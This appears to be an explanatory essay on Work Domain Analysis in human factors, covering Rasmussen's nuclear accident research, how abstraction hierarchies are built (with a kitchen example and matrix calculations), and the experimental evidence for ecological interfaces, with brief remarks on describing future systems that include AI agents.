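# Work Domain Analysis as a Way to Describe Future Systems That Include AI Agents

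## What is Work Domain Analysis, and what problem was it made to solve?

Work Domain Analysis (WDA) is a method for describing a workplace or technical system by its purposes and the means available to achieve them. An analyst lists the system's purposes, the values by which people judge progress towards them, the functions the system must perform and the physical things available for performing them, then links these in a diagram called the abstraction hierarchy. The diagram does not show tasks, meaning who does what and in which order. The method belongs to human factors, the field that fits machines and workplaces to the people who use them. WDA grew out of research on nuclear plants, and researchers have since applied it to hospitals, petrochemical plants and military aircraft.

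The analyst usually describes a sociotechnical system, which is the people, organisation and technology that together do a body of work. A control room is an example if we count the crew, shift rules and instruments as well as the panels.

### From reliable hardware to the people running it

Work Domain Analysis (WDA) comes from Risø National Laboratory, which Denmark set up for research on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer, led the work in its electronics department. In the early 1960s, his group studied the reliability of reactor instruments. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) recounts that the group could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) explains why more engineering could not solve this problem. A designer cannot account for every combination of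 rare faults, and spare equipment for a very rare fault may cost more than it is worth. Safety therefore also depended on the human element, which Rasmussen and a colleague later called "the imp of the system". Human operators can improvise when something unexpected happens, but they also make mistakes.

To learn where operators went wrong, Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965 (*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, 1969). Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants treating radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot-cell plants, where staff handle highly radioactive material behind shielding. Human error started about three quarters of them. Simple accidental manipulations played a major part in only three cases, presumably because designers had foreseen such slips and guarded against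 them. Most of the accidents began during non-routine work such as maintenance, experiments or a plant's first period of operation. In nearly all of them, Rasmussen judged, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the actual state of the plant.

He acknowledged that the cases were few and complicated, and that he could draw only very general lessons from them, by his own subjective judgement. But he also looked at air accidents, where no automatic shutdown protects the crew, and there too the problems arose mostly in complex, non-routine situations such as landing in bad weather. According to Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, the Risø researchers' analyses of human error eventually covered more than 645 reports from the nuclear and aviation industries.

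The accident record gave Rasmussen two reasons to doubt that better procedures would prevent operator error. First, no one can write a procedure for an unforeseen event. Second, operators did not always follow the procedures they had, and this was a significant feature of about a third of the nuclear cases. Procedures that guard against infrequent dangers get in the way on ordinary days, so operators "improve" them and use up the safety margin without noticing. Rasmussen advised giving operators adequate information before resorting to stricter control, since their ability to adapt is one of the main reasons for having them in the plant.

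Information does not help a person who disbelieves it. Reactor operators tended to distrust readings that pointed to a rare but risky state. Rasmussen compared them with the French astronomer Lalande. In 1795 Lalande saw that a "star" had moved between two nights, assumed he had made an error, and crossed out the earlier record, so he failed to discover Neptune.

This raised the question of how an engineer should describe a plant to operators who need to know its state. Rasmussen's group studied how skilled people think about equipment when it breaks. They asked electronics technicians to find faults in instruments while thinking aloud into a tape recorder. Naikar reports that in the main study, six technicians worked on eight types of instrument, each with a particular fault, and that the researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail.

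Early results surprised the engineers a little, because the technicians seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit. They ran through simple checks that had worked before, even when the instrument's screen showed strong clues about the fault, and these checks usually found it. Designers thought quite differently, and Rasmussen warned them against building displays around their own way of thinking. He still had to provide for the rare and dangerous case in which the usual checks fail.

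The fuller analysis, a study of operators at a conventional power plant, and other researchers' work on problem solving showed that people moved back and forth between thinking about what a system is for and thinking about its physical parts. They also moved between the whole system and single components, and they tended to think about purposes when considering the whole and physical detail when considering the parts. Technicians took different routes to a fault, but the researchers could plot every route on the same map. Rasmussen proposed that map as a general way to describe complex systems. It became the abstraction hierarchy, which usually has five levels running from purposes down to physical objects.

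### Constraints instead of tasks

The standard way to study work is task analysis. An analyst watches or interviews people, then breaks the job into a sequence of acts. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, accept that this suits stable work, where staff do much the same thing for years, but they argue that computers were making work less stable. In a factory that retools for each customer, people decide what the task is as they go, so there may be no settled sequence to write down.

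Their second complaint bears more directly on new technology. Most jobs allow many ways of reaching the same result, but habit and company tradition reduce these to a few, and in time people forget the others. An analyst who studies only current practice will miss those others too. A firm that plans its new machines from such a study risks building its old habits into them.

Work Domain Analysis (WDA) starts from constraints, which in this literature are limits on action that hold in every situation. Some actions are impossible because the equipment cannot perform them, and others are unacceptable because they would defeat the system's purpose. Workers can choose any action within these limits.

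*Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, uses a house to explain the difference between analysing tasks and analysing constraints. If an analyst observes how a family gets in, a task analysis will probably record that they use the front door. It will not record that someone who has forgotten the keys climbs through a window, unless the analyst is there on the right day. An analyst of constraints would note where the walls, doors and windows are, from which anyone can work out that a person could enter by the front door, the back door, a window or even the chimney. Similarly, nobody could list every path through the rooms, but a floor plan covers them all.

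People's purposes limit their behaviour, just as physical barriers such as walls do. A family may order a takeaway to save time, or paint the house themselves to save money. A description that includes those aims allows for both choices, and for others the family has not yet made.

The description stays small because it uses categories. A model of a home, for example, includes "cooking" but not boiling pasta or frying fish, so a few general functions can cover a very large number of particular acts. As a result, WDA alone cannot be used to predict which act a person will choose.

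### What holds the system to its course

Causal constraints, such as the strength of a wall or the heat a boiler can produce, come from physical laws, while intentional constraints come from rules, conventions, values and people's intentions. Naikar and colleagues illustrate intentional constraints with a household that wants to spend less than it earns. It earns $500 a week on average and spends $450. One member is considering a hobby that costs about $100 a week, which would raise spending to about $550. Anyone who knows the household's aim can make a fair guess at the decision without using physical laws.

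Most systems contain both kinds, in different proportions. An industrial process plant is mostly causal, and a university is mostly intentional. The balance also depends on what the analyst is studying. A house is mainly causal to someone studying how it provides shelter, but mainly intentional to someone studying the wellbeing of the family inside.

In 1990, Rasmussen and colleagues placed some machines at the same end of this scale as people, among the systems whose regularity depends on intentions. Their examples included complex computer programs and expert systems, the programs of that period that applied rules taken from human specialists. They observed that a machine with enough internal autonomy still obeys the laws of nature, but that nobody making a decision in real time could predict it by working upwards from its parts. People do better to treat it as they would a chess opponent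 and reason downwards from what it is trying to achieve. Today's AI fits this category without any change to the scheme. But to predict an intentional system, they wrote, one needs to know its values, the input it is receiving and its internal limits. An experienced colleague knows these things tolerably well for a hospital department, but the values and limits of a new AI system may be in doubt.

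Analysts also call WDA event-independent. The same description holds on a quiet afternoon and in an emergency, because the plant's purposes and equipment don't change. A task description holds only for situations that somebody has observed or foreseen. Event-independence addresses the problem in the accident reports, because an operator facing something new has no procedure to follow but can still reason from what the plant is for and what its equipment can do.

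Naikar and colleagues say that goals and demands in complex systems change often, but the general purpose stays the same. A hospital ward exists to treat patients, whatever the staff are trying to get done tonight. The analysis doesn't depend on particular events, but it does have to be revised when the system itself is altered, just as a floor plan has to be redrawn when a builder bricks up a window or adds a door.

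### The rest of the framework

WDA is the first phase of a larger framework, Cognitive Work Analysis (CWA). The 1990 Risø taxonomy divided the analysis into seven dimensions. The version now in common use has five phases and follows a 1999 book by Kim Vicente, who also wrote the history of the Risø research. Each phase deals with a different source of constraint:

1. Work domain analysis covers the purposes, values, functions and physical resources of the system.
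2. Control task analysis covers the activity that people must carry out to meet those purposes with those resources.
3. Strategies analysis covers the different ways of carrying out that activity.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who can do the work and how they can share it.
5. Worker competencies analysis covers the perceptual and mental abilities that the work demands.

WDA comes first because the later phases depend on it. An analyst must know what a system is for and what it contains before saying what activity it needs. Burns (2013), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, writes that the last two phases were neglected for many years because most people assumed that designers could not control team structure or staff skills. This neglect is a problem for anyone planning to bring AI into a workplace, since the question of which work to hand over belongs to the fourth phase,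 one of those two.

### Systems that nobody can watch yet

An envisioned system is one that somebody has planned or imagined but nobody can yet observe in use. Rasmussen argued in *Mental Models and the Control of Actions in Complex Environments* that fast-changing technology creates a need to assess the function and safety of new concepts in advance, and that exact quantitative models cannot do this for complex systems that include people. Task analysis is difficult for envisioned systems because there are no workers to observe. WDA is easier to apply because a planned hospital or aircraft already has purposes, and its designers usually have some idea of the equipment.

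AI agents make this harder. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. One example is a program that receives a bug report, reads and edits the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Some agents have open-ended capabilities, meaning that no one can list in advance everything they can do, because they can combine their tools, write new ones, or find uses for them that their designers did not foresee. For instance, an agent that has no tool for reading a certain kind of file may write one.

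The plants for which Rasmussen's group developed their ideas could behave in ways that surprised everyone, but their parts were well specified. An engineer could write down what a pump was able to do. The operator was the flexible element, and WDA dealt with that flexibility by describing the surroundings in which the operator acted. An AI agent can be as flexible as an operator, yet it is also equipment that an analyst would expect to list among the system's resources. WDA may still be able to describe a future system in which one part can do things nobody listed, but this depends a good deal on whether the agent's unlisted abilities only add new ways to serve the purposes and functions already in the description, or also change the functions and priorities.

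## How is an abstraction hierarchy built?

An abstraction hierarchy usually describes the same system at five levels, using different terms at each level. Rasmussen first named the levels for process plants and later proposed new labels that also suit hospitals, offices and homes. Analysts still use both sets. The kitchen entries in this table come from Naikar and colleagues' model of a home.

| Level | Newer label | Older label | Some entries for a kitchen |
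|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional purposes | Functional purpose | Provision of meals, health, time savings |
| 2 | Values and priority measures | Abstract function | Chore time below *n* hours a week, maximise hygiene |
| 3 | Purpose-related functions | Generalised function | Storage, preparation, cooking, cleaning |
| 4 | Object-related processes | Physical function | Cooling, heating, cutting, washing |
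| 5 | Physical objects | Physical form | Fridge, stove, utensils, sink |

### What belongs on each level

Functional purposes include the system's main reason for existing, the other aims of the people in it, and the external limits on it. The main purpose of a home is shelter, without which it would probably stand empty. The residents may also want wellbeing, defined in the model as health, happiness and prosperity. The external limits may be laws, such as noise regulations, or customs, such as recycling where no law requires it. These purposes and limits can conflict, as when a family wants a second storey and planning law forbids it. Temporary goals, such as getting the bathroom clean, do not belong on this level.

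Values and priority measures are the criteria people use to judge progress towards the purposes and to decide how much time, money or material each function gets. For example, "minimise risk of injury" is a criterion for the purpose of safety. A criterion can be a fixed target, such as an income that exceeds expenses by $500 a week, or a direction, such as minimising expenses. The choice affects behaviour, because a household can spend whatever is left after meeting a fixed target, but has to keep saving if its criterion is to minimise expenses.

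In models of power plants, this second level often contains flows of mass and energy, which obey conservation laws. The older label, "abstract function", fits these better. *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding* applies the older labels to a bicycle. The purpose is to move around, the abstract function is that the wheels turn, and the generalised function is to transmit motion to the wheels. Turning wheels are not a criterion, so an analyst can't always swap the two sets of labels and keep the same entries.

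Purpose-related functions are the general functions the system must perform, whatever equipment it has. "Cleaning" belongs here because a person can clean with a wet sponge or a dry cloth. The best names for these functions are usually the words people in the field already use, such as "marketing" and "accounting" in an office.

Object-related processes are what the objects can and cannot do. They are easy to confuse with functions. The pipes in a dishwasher will carry water until someone changes them, but people choose what to use the water for, normally washing and rinsing. Naikar and colleagues add that people could also drink it if necessary. An object's name may not convey everything it can do. In a nuclear power plant, the same pump circulates fluid during production and can heat it during start-up, so an analyst who writes only "pump" at this level leaves out the heating.

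Physical objects include tools, buildings, categories of staff, terrain, and weather. The analyst may also record their appearance and layout if these matter to the problem.

### How to test a link

The analyst links the levels by asking "how" and "why" about each entry. For "cooking", the level below should show how the kitchen provides it (by heating), and the level above should show why people do it (partly to maximise nutrition). The analyst can start from any entry. For "heating", the stove is the how and cooking is the why.

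Beginners often have trouble with the links between functions and values. In the hierarchy, the value "chore time below *n* hours a week" is a reason to organise cooking and cleaning efficiently, which is the means of meeting it. The value seems to answer "how" because it sounds like a description of how well people must cook and clean.

In his 1999 book, Vicente insists that the links show only structural means, not action means. A fireplace and a furnace are structural means of getting warm because they are resources a person can use. Going down to the basement and lighting the fire are action means because they are steps in a task. An analyst who puts such steps into the diagram has gone back to task analysis.

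Another common mistake is to add detail when moving down a level. For example, boiling pasta does not belong under cooking because it is a kind of cooking, not a means to it. The entry under cooking should describe what the kitchen's equipment can do, rather than what the kitchen is for.

Most entries have several links in each direction. A family can prepare a meal with a stove, an oven or a microwave, and it can use one telephone line for calls or for an internet connection. If every function had exactly one means and every means served one function, people would have no choice about how to do the work. Shared means also create conflicts. On the older kind of line that Naikar and colleagues assume, a person who wants to make a call has to wait for someone else to disconnect from the internet.

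The links carry the effects of a change up and down the hierarchy. If a family decides to save $100 a week instead of $50, the effects run downwards, and the family may eat at home more often. If the dishwasher breaks, the effects run upwards, because washing up takes longer and leaves the family less time for other things.

### Wholes and parts

Analysts can add a second axis that runs from the whole system to its subsystems and then to their components. The resulting grid is called the abstraction-decomposition space. In the model of the home, the columns are the whole house, its rooms (such as the kitchen) and the contents of the rooms (such as the dishwasher). Each row describes the home in different terms, and the columns add detail from left to right. The bottom row, for example, runs from the layout of the whole house to the shelves, pipes and dials of the dishwasher.

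The same entry can be at different levels in different columns. Storage, cooking and cleaning are functions in the kitchen column. In the column for the whole house, they are one level lower, as object-related processes, because the kitchen is one of the house's objects and cooking is something it can do. Washing and rinsing are processes in the kitchen column and functions in the dishwasher column. An analyst therefore has to define the system before deciding where an entry belongs.

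Many published hierarchies have no second axis, which makes it easy to mix the columns by accident. If a level contains some criteria for the whole house and some for the dishwasher, it may not describe either completely. Naikar and colleagues recommend at least sketching the grid first, even if the final diagram will show only one column.

They also advise analysts to divide the system rather than the individual entries. A house divides naturally into rooms, but cooking has no parts in the same sense. Analysts who try to divide cooking tend to end up with kinds of cooking, recipe steps or a list of pots. It is better to divide the house and then build a separate hierarchy for each room. Few projects need every cell. The most useful ones usually lie on the diagonal from the purposes of the whole to the physical details of the parts, because the people in Rasmussen's studies tended to think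 along that diagonal.

The grid also depends on whose view the analyst takes. Residents see a television as one component of a home, but the person who repairs it sees it as the whole system. Naikar and colleagues cite a study of a nuclear control room design in which an ergonomist saw a console as a workspace that had to be comfortable, while a structural engineer saw it as furniture that had to be strong. An analyst can build a separate grid for each group and look for entries that the grids share, since a change to a shared object affects every group.

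### Using the kitchen model

The kitchen column lists six purposes: providing meals and drinks, saving money, saving time, protecting the environment, safety and health. The criteria are limits on weekly expenses and chore time, lower use of water and power, less risk of injury, better hygiene and better nutrition. The functions are storage, preparation, cooking, serving and cleaning. Below these are processes such as freezing, stirring and wiping, and below those are the contents of the room, such as the fridge and the broom.

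Suppose a family is considering replacing the oven with a dishwasher. The oven provides heating, but so do the stove and the microwave, so the family could still cook. The dishwasher provides washing, which serves cleaning, and this could reduce chore time and so serve the purpose of saving time. The family should also check the links to expenses and to water and power use, because the purchase may work against saving money and protecting the environment. The model shows what the family would gain and lose, including effects they might not have considered. It doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't capture preferences such as how much they like roast dinners.

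### The nine steps

Naikar and colleagues set out nine steps for building a model. The first five are decisions made before drawing anything.

1. Purpose of the analysis. The analyst writes down the problem and how the model will help to solve it. For a family planning indoor renovations, the top three levels could describe what the residents need, and the bottom two could describe what the house now offers.
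2. Project constraints. The analyst notes the limits on time, money and staff, and produces a scope that fits them. If the family can afford to renovate only two rooms, the model may need to cover only those rooms.
3. Boundary. The analyst defines which part of the world counts as the system. It should contain things that affect one another strongly and affect the surroundings less. For the renovation, this might be the inside of the house without the garden or garage.
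4. Nature of the constraints. The analyst places the system on the scale from causal to intentional. The result indicates whether to look mainly for physical laws or for policies, customs and motives.
5. Sources of information. The analyst lists documents, places to observe and people to consult, and matches them to the levels. Policy papers and executives are useful for the top two levels, training manuals and team leaders for functions, and technical manuals and engineers for the bottom two. Long-serving workers may no longer notice the constraints on their work, so the list should include other kinds of expert.
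6. First version. The analyst takes notes from existing documents and general observation, groups the particular cases into categories, and sorts the categories into levels. The analyst then sketches the grid, summarises what each cell would contain, chooses which cells to fill, and fills them. This step also produces a glossary, because a short entry such as "wellbeing" can mean many things. Finally, the analyst rereads the notes for anything that doesn't fit.
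7. Second version. The analyst fills the gaps, working on one or two cells at a time, through closer observation, demonstrations, interviews and group discussions. Interviews about difficult incidents are particularly useful, because people are more likely to think about constraints when their routines fail. The product is a fuller grid and glossary.
8. Third version. Experts review the model one part at a time, answering questions such as "are these all the functions of a kitchen?" If they dispute its structure, the analyst looks for evidence in the earlier notes and, if necessary, collects more from different experts. The product is a corrected model.
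9. Validation. The analyst takes material that played no part in building the model, such as incident reports, and checks whether everything the workers took into account has a place in it. This produces a list of gaps or, if there are none, some support for the model. The support extends only to the kinds of situation that the analyst checked, so these should include unfamiliar ones.

The order of the steps is not strict. Naikar and colleagues suggest a quick trial run of the first six, because a rough grid may show that the analyst has chosen the wrong boundary or even the wrong problem.

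Krupp, Steege and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit*, used these steps to study how nurses in two American intensive care units decide when to get patients moving. They drafted a hierarchy from hospital policies and published guidelines. They then observed nurses for 32 hours and interviewed 20 of them, asking the later interviewees to look for missing, unclear or redundant categories in the draft. The finished model has four values: better patient outcomes, nurses' safety, nurses' competence, and moving patients through the unit quickly. The last can compete with mobility. One nurse wanted to keep a patient out of bed longer but put the patient back because two very sick patients were about to arrive. A clinical guideline might easily omit that sort of pressure. The researchers interviewed only nurses, so their model may omit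 things that physiotherapists or managers know better.

The boundary can be harder to settle in a hospital than in a house. Aminoff and Meijer (2021), in *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation*, studied a video service that lets specialists advise colleagues at other hospitals during a difficult endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts and pancreas. The procedure takes place in one room, with one team, for a limited time. But the staff constantly had to balance clinical work against administrative demands, outside bodies influenced their research and training, and the main hospital reorganised during the study. Aminoff and Meijer therefore stopped looking for a strict boundary. They distinguished foreground functions, which are central during the procedure, from background ones, and included both in the model. This is sensible if the aim is to understand the setting, but it gives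 the analyst no obvious place to stop.

To help with steps 6 to 8, Naikar and colleagues list questions for each level, such as "What can the physical objects in the work system do or afford?" Oh and Ham (2018), in *Effective Use of Key Questions and Keywords for Work Domain Analysis*, had three experienced analysts review the list. They found some repetition. They also thought the second-level questions suited human activity better than tightly coupled machinery, so they added a question about conservation laws for engineers. They thought the questions for the bottom two levels favoured physical systems, so for human organisations they asked about "conceptual entities" as well as physical objects. A list of questions can therefore bias a model towards one kind of system, even when its labels are general.

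### The hierarchy as a graph

A finished hierarchy is a layered graph, meaning a set of points arranged in rows with links only between neighbouring rows. An analyst can therefore trace effects by arithmetic. The following illustration takes its entries from the kitchen model, but its links are invented and it leaves out most of the kitchen.

Write 1 where there is a link and 0 where there is none. Matrix A links objects to processes:

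| A | Cooling | Heating | Cutting | Washing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stove | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sink | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Matrix B links processes to functions:

| B | Storage | Preparation | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cutting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
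| Washing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying A by B links objects directly to functions. To get the entry for the sink and cleaning, we multiply each number in the sink's row of A by the matching number in the cleaning column of B, then add the products: (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. In general, the entry for object *i* and function *j* is the sum of A*ik* × B*kj* over every process *k*. Each term equals 1 only if the object provides the process and the process serves the function, so the sum counts the processes that link the object to the function.

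Two more matrices complete the climb. In matrix C, storage serves hygiene, preparation and cooking each serve nutrition and the limit on chore time, and cleaning serves hygiene and the limit on chore time. In matrix D, nutrition and hygiene serve health, and the limit on chore time serves time savings. The product A × B × C × D counts the paths from each object to each purpose. This table puts the two results side by side:

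| | Storage | Preparation | Cooking | Cleaning | Health | Time savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stove | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microwave | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the sink's row and adding up the function columns shows what happens if the family loses the sink. Cleaning falls from 1 to 0, so it has no means left. Preparation falls from 2 to 1, because the utensils still support it. Losing the stove would be less serious, since the microwave would still support cooking.

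The arithmetic can produce false links when a category is too broad. If we add a dishwasher and link it to washing, cleaning is still possible without the sink. But the arithmetic also links the dishwasher to preparation, even though the family can't use it to rinse lettuce. The single entry "washing" covers two tasks that need different equipment, so an analyst who cares about the difference would have to split it.

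The count also treats every path as an alternative, but Naikar and colleagues point out that links can also represent combinations. A person can sit on a chair or a bench, but needs both pen and paper, or both chalk and a blackboard, to write. If preparing a meal requires both washing and cutting, losing the sink stops it, even though the count is still 1. The matrices cannot express this difference, so the analyst has to record separately, for each function, which of its means it needs together and which can replace one another.

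The number of paths does not measure importance. The sink has two paths to health and the fridge has one, but this doesn't make the sink twice as important. If the analyst replaced "cleaning" with "washing up" and "wiping surfaces", and linked each one as "cleaning" had been linked, the sink would gain another path to health even though nothing in the kitchen had changed. A 1 also doesn't show how strong an effect is, or whether it is welcome. Cooking at home saves money but takes time, and both effects would appear as a 1.

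Finally, a 0 means only that the analyst drew no link. According to Naikar and colleagues, the links in published models usually show what designers built into the system or what workers did in particular situations, but workers can create others. For example, a family with no kitchen sink can wash dishes in the bath, and a deletion test will miss this unless the analyst has thought of it.

### Disputes that change the drawing

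Rasmussen and Vicente disagreed about whether five levels are always right. Rasmussen developed the five levels while working on process control and manufacturing, then tested them on hospitals and libraries. He once suspected that they might only reflect the nature of thermodynamic systems, but later became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient. Vicente accepted that the five had been useful in many settings, but saw no reason to expect the same five everywhere.

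Most published models have five levels, though some have three or four. Oh and Ham argue that theory doesn't fix the number of levels, but that five are enough for most complex systems. The popularity of five levels is weak evidence that all five are necessary, because analysts usually start with five labels and a list of questions for each, so they are likely to find something to put under every label. A fairer test would be to start from what workers say and do, and see how many kinds of concept emerge. Naikar and colleagues outline such a procedure but acknowledge that it needs more research.

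They also distinguish the number of levels workers use in their thinking from the number an analyst needs for a given problem. They suggest that in some studies of a home, the analyst could leave out object-related processes and link the stove directly to cooking. This simplifies the drawing and combines matrices A and B into one. But the drawing no longer shows what the stove can do apart from cooking, so it would be a poor choice for anyone interested in new uses of existing equipment.

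The other dispute is about whether activity may appear in the model. Rasmussen and his co-authors described WDA as producing an inventory that included activities, and they often used verbs. Vicente wanted to keep activity out. He borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose path across a beach is complicated largely because the beach is uneven. He argued that WDA should describe the beach and leave the ant's behaviour to the later phases of Cognitive Work Analysis.

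Naikar and colleagues think that the two positions are compatible. A model of a beach can include walking and sleeping, since these are general possibilities that the beach offers, but it should not include the route that someone walked. A model of a kitchen can likewise include "cooking", but not "put water in the pot, then light the stove". There is a separate controversy over whether the model may include the people and machines that do the cooking.

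Vicente preferred nouns for the entries in the hierarchy, so that nobody would mistake the model for a list of tasks, and Oh and Ham also recommend noun phrases. But "cooking" can be a noun or a verb, and "maximisation of leisure time" is a clumsy way to say that people want more leisure. Naikar and colleagues advise using nouns where they sound natural and explaining each entry properly in the glossary.

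Some entries remain hard to classify. The intensive care model by Krupp and colleagues lists "vigilance" as a function, meaning that nurses monitor a patient's stability throughout a shift. This could describe the work domain, if it means that the unit must have some way of monitoring patients, or the workers' behavior, if it means that nurses keep watching the monitor. The distinction matters to anyone redesigning the work, because patients will need monitoring whoever or whatever does it, but a designer could change how nurses do it now.

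## How good is the evidence that these models are right and useful?

Researchers have tested three claims about the abstraction hierarchy: that its levels match the way people reason about complex systems, that designs based on it help people work better, and that different analysts studying the same system produce the same model. Evidence for one claim provides little support for the others. For instance, a display could help operators even if a second analyst would have drawn the hierarchy behind it quite differently.

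### Do people reason in these levels?

The evidence for this claim comes from verbal protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud while they work. Researchers assign each remark to a cell of the abstraction-decomposition space. For example, "this instrument isn't measuring anything" is about the purpose of the whole instrument, and "this resistor looks burnt" is about the physical state of a component. Joining the cells in the order of the remarks gives a path through the space. Every path fit within the space in Rasmussen and Jensen's 1974 study of electronics technicians. Naikar and colleagues report that the same was true when Vicente's group studied people running a simulated process plant in 1995.

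This is a fairly easy test to pass. Almost anything a person says about a machine concerns what it is for, what it does or what it is made of, so most remarks will fit one of the five levels. A harder test would compare how well the five levels and some other set fit the remarks. The 1974 protocols also aren't independent support, because Rasmussen's group used such protocols to develop the levels. Rasmussen and Lind say their multilevel description of a plant is closely related to descriptions derived from verbal protocols. The 1995 study is more independent, since it used different people and equipment.

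The protocols are also more informative about repairing equipment than about running a plant. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, reports that his group analysed 40 troubleshooting protocols in detail, although Naikar's later history gives 30 for the main study. The technicians' remarks contained detailed information about how they reasoned. The group learned much less from recordings of operators starting up power stations, who had several tasks going at once and mostly stated what they knew about the plant. These operators rarely read out a number or mentioned a plan, and they seemed to know where to look without working it out. Rasmussen concluded that much of their skill could not be put into words. He acknowledged that analysts needed the model they were seeking to make sense of these recordings, and he called for checks by other experimental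 methods.

The people Rasmussen wanted to design displays for gave the least evidence about how they thought. They explained more when something unfamiliar happened, which is when the hierarchy should be most useful, but his group found it hard to collect enough of these episodes.

In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (1985), Rasmussen claimed that the knowledge of someone controlling a complex system "can be structured" in several levels of abstraction. The protocols support this modest claim, but they don't show that people think in five levels. An analyst may not need them to, because a hierarchy could describe a plant's constraints correctly even if no operator thought in its terms, just as a floor plan can be correct even if the residents have never seen it. Whether people think this way matters more for displays, because operators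 have to read them under pressure.

### Do people work better with the resulting designs?

Most of the experiments concern ecological interfaces, displays that make the constraints of the work visible. A conventional display might show the valve settings and the water level in a tank. An ecological display would also show whether the water flowing in and out accounts for the change in level. If it doesn't, the tank may be leaking, and the operator can see that something is wrong even if no designer foresaw that leak.

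Much of the laboratory research used DURESS, a small simulated plant in which one person controls the flow and heating of water. The experimenters introduce faults into the simulation, so they know the correct diagnosis of each one.

Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, built two interfaces for DURESS. One showed only physical information, while the other added functional variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy. The results of their first experiment were consistent with the claim that the fuller interface supports problem solving better, and they described this as "some initial support" for the approach. They also found some evidence that people needed theoretical expertise to benefit fully.

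Their second experiment tests how people reason better than placing remarks on a grid does. People who diagnosed faults well with the fuller interface tended to start at a high level of abstraction and work down to the details, as the theory predicted. The prediction could have failed, since good diagnosticians might have started by checking valves. But the result doesn't prove that starting high caused the success, because more capable people may prefer to search that way. Previous experience with DURESS was the most reliable predictor of performance among the background variables that Vicente and colleagues examined.

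A short experiment may also find a difference that disappears with practice. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study using DURESS II, a later version of the simulation. One group used an ecological interface and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, the groups swapped interfaces. Individuals differed substantially, but overall the ecological interface helped people detect and compensate for faults faster and diagnose them more accurately.

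DURESS is much simpler than a real plant. Burns points out that one person with fairly low competence can run it, so it is a weak test of questions about teams or expert skill. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, therefore tested an ecological interface with professional operators in a full-scale petrochemical simulator, and his results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. The nuclear industry, where the hierarchy began, still had no comparable test.

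Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, supplied one. They recruited six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor and tested them in a simulator of the same kind of plant at Halden in Norway. They had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so they analysed only the performance of each crew's turbine operator. They compared three types of display:

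- Traditional displays, which were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- Advanced displays, which kept the same diagrams but added some graphics and small trend charts.
- Ecological displays, based on WDA.

After about seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios, using each type of display twice. Plant procedures covered the problem in only three of the scenarios. Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes before the first alarm and a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Experts had listed the best responses in advance, and one expert watched the crews and awarded points for those responses. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the operators' own ratings of their workload.

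Their main results were:

| Question | Test result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Did the type of display affect performance overall? | F = 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Did its effect depend on whether procedures covered the problem? | F = 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Did its effect depend on the phase? | F = 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Did its effect depend on both together? | F = 6.08 | 0.02 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. The first row therefore gives no evidence that one type of display was better overall. The last row reflects a marked advantage for the ecological displays in one situation, when operators were watching for a problem that no procedure covered, before any alarm had sounded. This combined effect accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

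Rasmussen wanted the hierarchy to help people detect unforeseen problems early, so this result is encouraging. The theory also predicted an advantage in dealing with those problems after the alarm, but Lau and colleagues did not find one. The early-detection result is also statistically fragile. Each crew met each combination of display and problem type once, so the advantage depends on six scores for each display. The analysis tested seven effects, so a single p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

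The workload adjustment makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers wanted to measure problem solving separately from the effect of being busy, but the newer displays had also improved the workload ratings. If a display helps people partly by making the job easier, adjusting for workload removes some of that benefit from the scores. A plant manager therefore can't tell from the adjusted scores how much better the operators would perform.

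All of these experiments compare whole displays, and an ecological display differs from a conventional one in at least two ways. It contains different information, chosen using WDA, and it presents that information in graphics designed to suit human perception. Lau and colleagues expected both to help. Because the experiments change both at once, they can't show how much of the improvement came from WDA.

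Ecological interfaces may not all be the same kind of thing. Their graphics should follow Rasmussen's distinction between acting from practised skill, following a rule, and reasoning from knowledge of the system. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On*, reviewed applications of the approach and found that 40% did not cite this distinction, although it is central to the original method. They also found that designers varied in how they used the hierarchy and what they added to it. A good result for one ecological interface is therefore limited evidence for another.

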